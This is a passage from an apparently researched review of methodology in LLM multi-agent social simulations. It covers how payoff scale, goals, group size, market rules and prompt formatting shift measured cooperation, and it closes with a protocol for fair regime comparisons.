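Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the numbers grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. For six of the ten pairs of models, the changes were negatively correlated. The pooled rate varies by only 15 percentage points, so averaging the models hides much of the difference between them.

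The gap between the highest and lowest rates is positive even when it reflects only noise. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see what gaps chance would produce. For every model, the observed gap was significantly larger.

Payoff scale also changed the effect of the personality in the prompt. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The cause is unknown. Small decimals may be unfamiliar to the models, or the crime story and the personality may matter more when the numbers look trivial. If an experimenter states payoffs in whole tokens under one regime and in fractions of a token under another, a difference in behavior could come from the scale rather than the rule.

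### The goal and what agents can see

Abdullah X had four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw how much all four tasks needed and what they were worth, then requested capacity for its own task. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, each agent received the same proportion of its request.

Efficiency was 0.997 when GPT-4.1 Mini agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff, but fell to 0.825 when they were instructed to maximise total welfare. Agents with the selfish goal did not request more than they needed, whereas some with the shared goal reasoned that serving the whole system justified requesting enough to cover demand beyond their own task.

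Suppose four tasks need 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. If every agent asks for what it needs, all four tasks are fully supplied. If every agent asks for 100, each gets 25, so the two larger tasks run short and the two smaller ones leave 20 units unused. The loss arises because agents with smaller tasks exaggerate by a larger factor. If all agents exaggerated by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and there would be no loss.

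Abdullah X noticed this result only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 0.12 to 0.22), but it comes from one model in a one-round game. The fall also makes rules look more useful under the shared goal, where a hidden cap of 30 units per request raised efficiency from 0.825 to 0.958. Under the selfish goal, no rule could have added more than 0.003.

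The same study compared this hidden cap with a visible one that the environment enforced identically. Among agents that needed less than 30 units, making the cap visible raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 under the selfish goal and from 2 to 16 out of 256 under the shared goal. A short instruction to request only what the task needed eliminated these requests. The effect is small, but comparing a visible cap with no cap combines the effect of the limit with the effect of suggesting that 30 is a normal amount to request. Including a group with a hidden cap separates the two effects.

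### Group size

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies as computer programs, some with selfish aims and some with collective ones. The programs then played without further calls to the model, which made large groups affordable. In one experiment, 512 simulated users tended to copy the model and aim of users who earned more. Welfare efficiency here runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. The last two columns, calculated from the published payoffs, give the score if nobody ever cooperates:

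| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | No cooperation, 4 | No cooperation, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 14% | 24% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The total payoff is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, because all the contributions are wasted. Universal free-riding therefore scores above zero, and the large groups' score of 23% is no better than that. Without the free-riding score for comparison, large groups would seem to handle collective risk much better than public goods.

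Group size also changes the incentive to contribute. The public goods game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. Raising the multiplier to 32 would restore the contributor's half, but each contributed token would then gain the group 31 tokens instead of 1. An experimenter therefore can't hold both the contributor's share and the group's gain fixed as group size changes. Any rule that expels members or lets them choose between groups also changes group size, and some of the rule's apparent effect may come from that change.

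### Rules that nobody lists

Every simulation has rules about who moves when, what each agent sees and how individual choices combine into an outcome. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, varied only such rules. Four buyers and four sellers, with the same private values and costs throughout, could each trade one unit per period. The table gives the gains from trade as a percentage of the maximum:

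| How they trade | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central matching of sealed bids | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 89 |
| Sellers post prices | 68 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Buyers post prices | 68 | 86 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Auction with agents acting in turn | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 | 72 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 | 56 |

Bargaining in pairs looks far better than the auction with Gemini, but far worse with each of the other models. Equity can change even when efficiency does not. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14% when buyers posted them, although the total gain was almost the same. The side that posted prices tended to offer too much.

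The common benchmark is also harder to reach under some rules than others. Under bargaining, random pairing sometimes puts the wrong traders together, so even perfectly honest traders would realise only 84% of the maximum on average. Gemini's 81% is close to the best this rule allows. Of bargaining's average 44-point shortfall, about 16 points come from the pairing and about 28 from how the agents bargained.

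In Borah's shared-resource experiment, the boss differs from the workers only in moving last and seeing their choices, yet survival fell sharply. If a study didn't report the order of moves, readers would probably attribute such a fall to the model.

### The call for robustness audits

Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it support. On their scale, an exploratory result needs the fewest checks, an explanation of why something happens needs more, and a policy recommendation needs the most.

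For their main evidence, the researchers wrote the instructions for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. The instructions tell agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), an October follow-up with 30 runs per condition, reports that two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose and 23.0% with the list. The largest gap between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Interaction between agents magnified the effect for most models. Switching from prose to the list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself.

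If a format shifted cooperation equally under all regimes, the comparison between them would still hold, but a 75-point shift leaves little room for that on a 100-point scale. A rule that brings cooperation to 95% in either format would appear to reduce it slightly with the prose and raise it greatly with the list. To check a comparison, researchers have to test every regime in every format.

*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) describes a small test of whether agents behave the same when their rules are reworded. The test also requires behaviour to change when the rules do, because an agent that ignores its rules is perfectly stable under rewording. In the game, a hospital manager decides whether to send supplies to another hospital, under either a shared regional arrangement or separate local ones.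 When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, both models tested responded strongly to the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was also fairly stable across four wordings, but GPT-5.6 Terra was not. In one condition, one wording produced transfers 89.9% of the time and the other three at most 0.9%. No independent raters checked that the wordings meant the same.

Defenders of simulations don't generally deny these problems. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had recommended simulations mainly for pilot and exploratory studies before the call for audits. It cites a test covering 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects on people, after adjustment for measurement error. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.915 between simulated and human effect sizes, but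 also reports that the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that researchers should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) is more critical, objecting that many studies offer a few selected transcripts and rarely measure how much runs differ.

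Much of this dispute is about whether simulated agents resemble people. They don't need to if the goal is to choose rules for AI agents that will actually share a resource, because those agents are what is being studied. But the agents' sensitivity to wording matters at least as much in that case, since different users will write different instructions.

Ye and colleagues also answer the objection that audits cost too much, suggesting that researchers check only the choices most likely to affect the claim. The cost is sometimes small, as in Abdullah X's study, where all 5,280 episodes cost about $3 in model calls, although long games with discussion cost far more. Checks also need not add runs. Instead of repeating one set-up 80 times per regime, researchers can run each combination of four models and four wordings five times. Five runs are too few to judge any one combination, but the 80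 runs together show whether the difference between regimes persists across models and wordings.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

- Change one rule at a time. Hold fixed the model version, temperature, number of agents, personalities, stated goal, payoff units, length of the run, order of moves and what each agent can see.
- If a rule both informs agents and restricts them, add a group that has the restriction without the information. If it lengthens the prompt, give the comparison group neutral text of the same length.
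- Before the first run, choose one main measure and the smallest difference that would matter, and set the number of runs accordingly. Use Wilson intervals for survival rates and correct the remaining tests for their number.
- Repeat the comparison with several models and wordings and at least two group sizes. Report the difference between regimes for each as well as the average.
- Report total return after enforcement costs, the lowest individual return, equality, survival rate and survival time together. Equality needs the total beside it because it is high both when everyone cooperates and when everyone defects.
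- Report how often agents obeyed the rule, how many messages they sent and whether a message cost them a move.
- State what the group would earn if nobody cooperated, the best possible total, and the most that agents could earn under each rule. If a benchmark changes between conditions, as the Stability Score's does when the multiplier changes, give the raw returns too.
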